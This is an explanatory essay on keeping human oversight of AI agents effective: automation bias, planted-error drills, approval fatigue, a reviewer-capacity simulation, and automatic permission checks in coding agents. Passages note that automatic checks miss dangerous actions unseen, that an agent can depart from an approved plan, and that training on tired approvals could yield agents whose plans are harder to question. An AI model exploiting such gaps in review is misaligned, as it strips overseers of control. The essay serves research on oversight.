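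Looking at the right information was not always enough. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to reject it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment's results for instructions and wrong diagnoses fit that conclusion, but its results for missed alarms do not. The experiment tested people on the same day as their training, so it doesn't show how long any benefit lasts. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study may have lost their extra alertness after a single correct task, so refresher training might have to be frequent.

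### Questions that make people think first

Another remedy is to interrupt people while they are deciding and require them to answer a question before they continue. Designers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested two of them in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

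In one question, people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. In the other, they had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. Some people got both questions, and some got neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it pointed out the planted error.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and people did not find the work more demanding. Asking both questions was no better than asking one, and may have been worse. People rated the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by user satisfaction would have picked the less effective question.

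Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the interruptions that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating. Frustrated users can usually turn a feature off or choose another product. The sessions in Ghosh and colleagues' own study lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether people keep paying attention over repeated use. Someone who thinks about a question on the fifth plan may click through it without thinking by the five hundredth, as happened with approval prompts.

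### Planting errors during ordinary work

Employers can plant errors to keep people alert and to measure how many errors they miss. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes inserting deliberate mistakes into an AI system's assistance. A user passes the drill by recognising and rejecting the mistake. The paper is a proposal, so the evidence on whether such drills improve checking comes mainly from studies of visual search.

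*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which students looked for rare letters among similar ones, and researchers planted extra targets. In one experiment, with 81 students, most of the planted targets were of one type. Planting them raised detection of real targets of that type from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other type rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Telling students whether they had found a planted target was not essential, but it seemed to help with the type planted less often.

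If the same holds for agents, planted requests to delete files would make a developer better at noticing dangerous deletions but not much better at noticing a leaked password. The planted errors would have to cover the real dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a team tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. That method also led people to report more targets that weren't there. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested planted targets as a replacement for the second reader who checks each mammogram in Australia. Volunteers searched for letters or blurred discs that stood in for tumours. With the discs, a single reader with planted targets found more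 of the real targets than two readers without planted targets, but also raised more false alarms. They found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes and advised against a clinical trial.

That comparison is a demanding test of planted targets, because the alternative was a second person checking. It does not show that they are useless to someone who works alone. False alarms also matter less in some jobs than in others. In breast screening, one can mean more tests for a healthy woman, whereas a developer who refuses a safe command may lose only a minute.

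Planting targets can add considerable time to checking. To raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, Chen and Howe had to add roughly 70 images for every 100 real ones. In their experiment with letters, people also took longer to decide that an image contained no target, averaging 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5. Presumably, some of that extra time went into the more careful search that planted targets are meant to produce.

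Drills may also lower users' opinion of the assistant. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people offered less money to use a diagram tool after seeing it make more errors. A user who doesn't know that an error was a drill will blame the assistant for it, so an employer should probably reveal each drill soon afterwards. Making the errors obvious would save time but test very little. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong scores in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts detected 55% of those that were four points out but only 29% of those that were two points out.

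### Asking for fewer approvals

Many people let AI agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 user reports and finds that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. Users need fewer prompts so that they have less reason to bypass them, and clearer prompts could help them understand what they are approving.

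In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to argue that asking a person to review every action an agent takes can be less safe than asking about only some. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to the person. With a low threshold, few actions go through unseen, but the person has more requests to review, and each one uses up some of their attention.

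The model describes the person with one formula:

chance of judging a request correctly = 1 − 0.02 × (number of requests so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. By the 50th, they stop a dangerous action only half the time, and from the 65th on, only one time in five. The table shows the results for three capacities.

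| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part. A real language model scored the risk of 125 difficult actions that Turan chose and labelled. Three language-model personas also labelled the actions, and they agreed only moderately about which ones were risky. Turan assumed that reviewers tire, and if they get worse quickly enough, it follows almost automatically that asking about everything is not safest. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that measures how real reviewers tire.

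The percentages also reflect an unusual set of actions. Turan had labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary work are safe. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 200 has about a 38% chance of stopping it. If the guard passes on only the 25 actions it considers riskiest, the reviewer judges all of them correctly, so the chance of stopping the dangerous action equals the chance that the guard includes it. Asking less is much safer if that chance is 80%, but asking about everything is safer if it is 30%, even though the reviewer tires.

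The assumption that a fresh reviewer stops every dangerous action matters just as much. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If a guard sends 80% of dangerous actions to a fresh reviewer who stops 17% of them, the reviewer prevents about 14% of the harm. Showing reviewers fewer prompts would remove the later decline in how many commands they stop, but we still wouldn't know why most testers missed the command early on.

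The formula also leaves out rest. In it, attention only declines, so the model can't show whether a break or a night's sleep would restore attention, or whether 50 requests spread over a week tire a person as much as 50 in an hour.

### The case for automatic checks

Two companies that make coding agents have moved routine approvals to an automatic check. Anthropic made the check the default in Claude Code, then in October 2026 announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Cursor has made a similar system the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that Cursor's check is a small agent. If the main agent tries to run a script, the checking agent can read the file to check what the script does. When it blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the main agent, which can often find a safer way to continue.

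This check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. A person who sees so few requests has little chance to get used to them and may have more reason to read each one. For example, if ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous and an automatic check sends the person 50 doubtful ones, including eight of the ten, then 16% of the requests the person sees are dangerous instead of 1%. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the check might make them more attentive, as planted errors do, without adding any work.

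Supporters can also point out that, in practice, the alternative is often no check at all, since many users switch permission prompts off. Users also seem to engage more with decisions about direction, judging by how often they reject plans. Under this approach, they would keep control of those decisions and of the most consequential actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

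The automatic check can also fail. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on ambiguous cases, found that Anthropic's check missed more than the company had reported. Users aren't asked to approve the actions it misses, so a user who sees no requests can't tell whether the agent did something dangerous. Approving a plan in advance may not solve this, because the agent can depart from the plan afterward.

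### The case for supporting the person

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging a fast stream of actions they did not choose. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose practice as the agent takes over more of the work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could produce agents whose plans are easier to skim and harder to question. Later users would then examine those plans even less.

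Proposals for keeping human checking effective include changes to both the product and the workplace. An agent could ask for the user's own view before showing its recommendation, or present related changes together. Employers could enforce breaks, move people between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. If reviewers spend less time while approvals stay the same, or don't spend longer on more complex work, that would suggest their attention is slipping. Missing a deliberately planted error could trigger a break or retraining.

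The paper reports no new experiment, and support for these proposals is uneven. Balepur and colleagues found that students who put code syntax into their instructions to an agent understood the resulting code best, which fits the idea that doing part of the work preserves understanding. But only 27 students used the agent, and those who could write such instructions may already have known more. Yu and colleagues found that among reviewers who handled code from several agents, approval rose by a similar 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. If habit caused the rise, switching reviewers from one agent to another might not break it, and rotation may need to take them away from agents altogether.

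Tracking review time is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge. An employer could use the records to judge performance, and reviewers who know this could leave a request open for a minute without reading it. Recorded review times would then look adequate even as checking got worse.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is still unfolding. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

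### What would decide between them

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose automatic checks and want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. It is still unclear whether people who see only a few difficult requests can judge them well without regular practice and other support.

No study described here tested whether people check better when an agent asks them less often. Anthropic compared testers early and late in a session, but did not give some of them fewer requests throughout. People reject plans more often than commands, but plans are a different kind of request, so the difference may not come from how often people are asked. Turan assumed that a person who has seen fewer requests judges them better.

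A direct test could randomly assign developers to three groups for several months. The first would review every action. The second would review only plans and doubtful requests, while an automatic check handled the rest. The third would work like the second, but with rotation, unaided practice and feedback on their reviewing. Researchers would plant harmless versions of dangerous requests and compare how many got through, including those the automatic check allowed. They would have to keep the planted requests rare, or the test itself might keep people alert.

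If the second group stopped a larger share of the dangerous requests it saw than the first, that would show people check better when asked less often. For fewer dangerous requests to get through overall, the automatic check would still have to refer enough of them to the developers. At the end, each developer could supervise an agent for a day with the automatic check switched off. If the second group did as well as the third, the case for rotation and practice would be much weaker. If it did worse, companies that remove routine approvals would have reason to use some of the time saved to keep their reviewers in practice.
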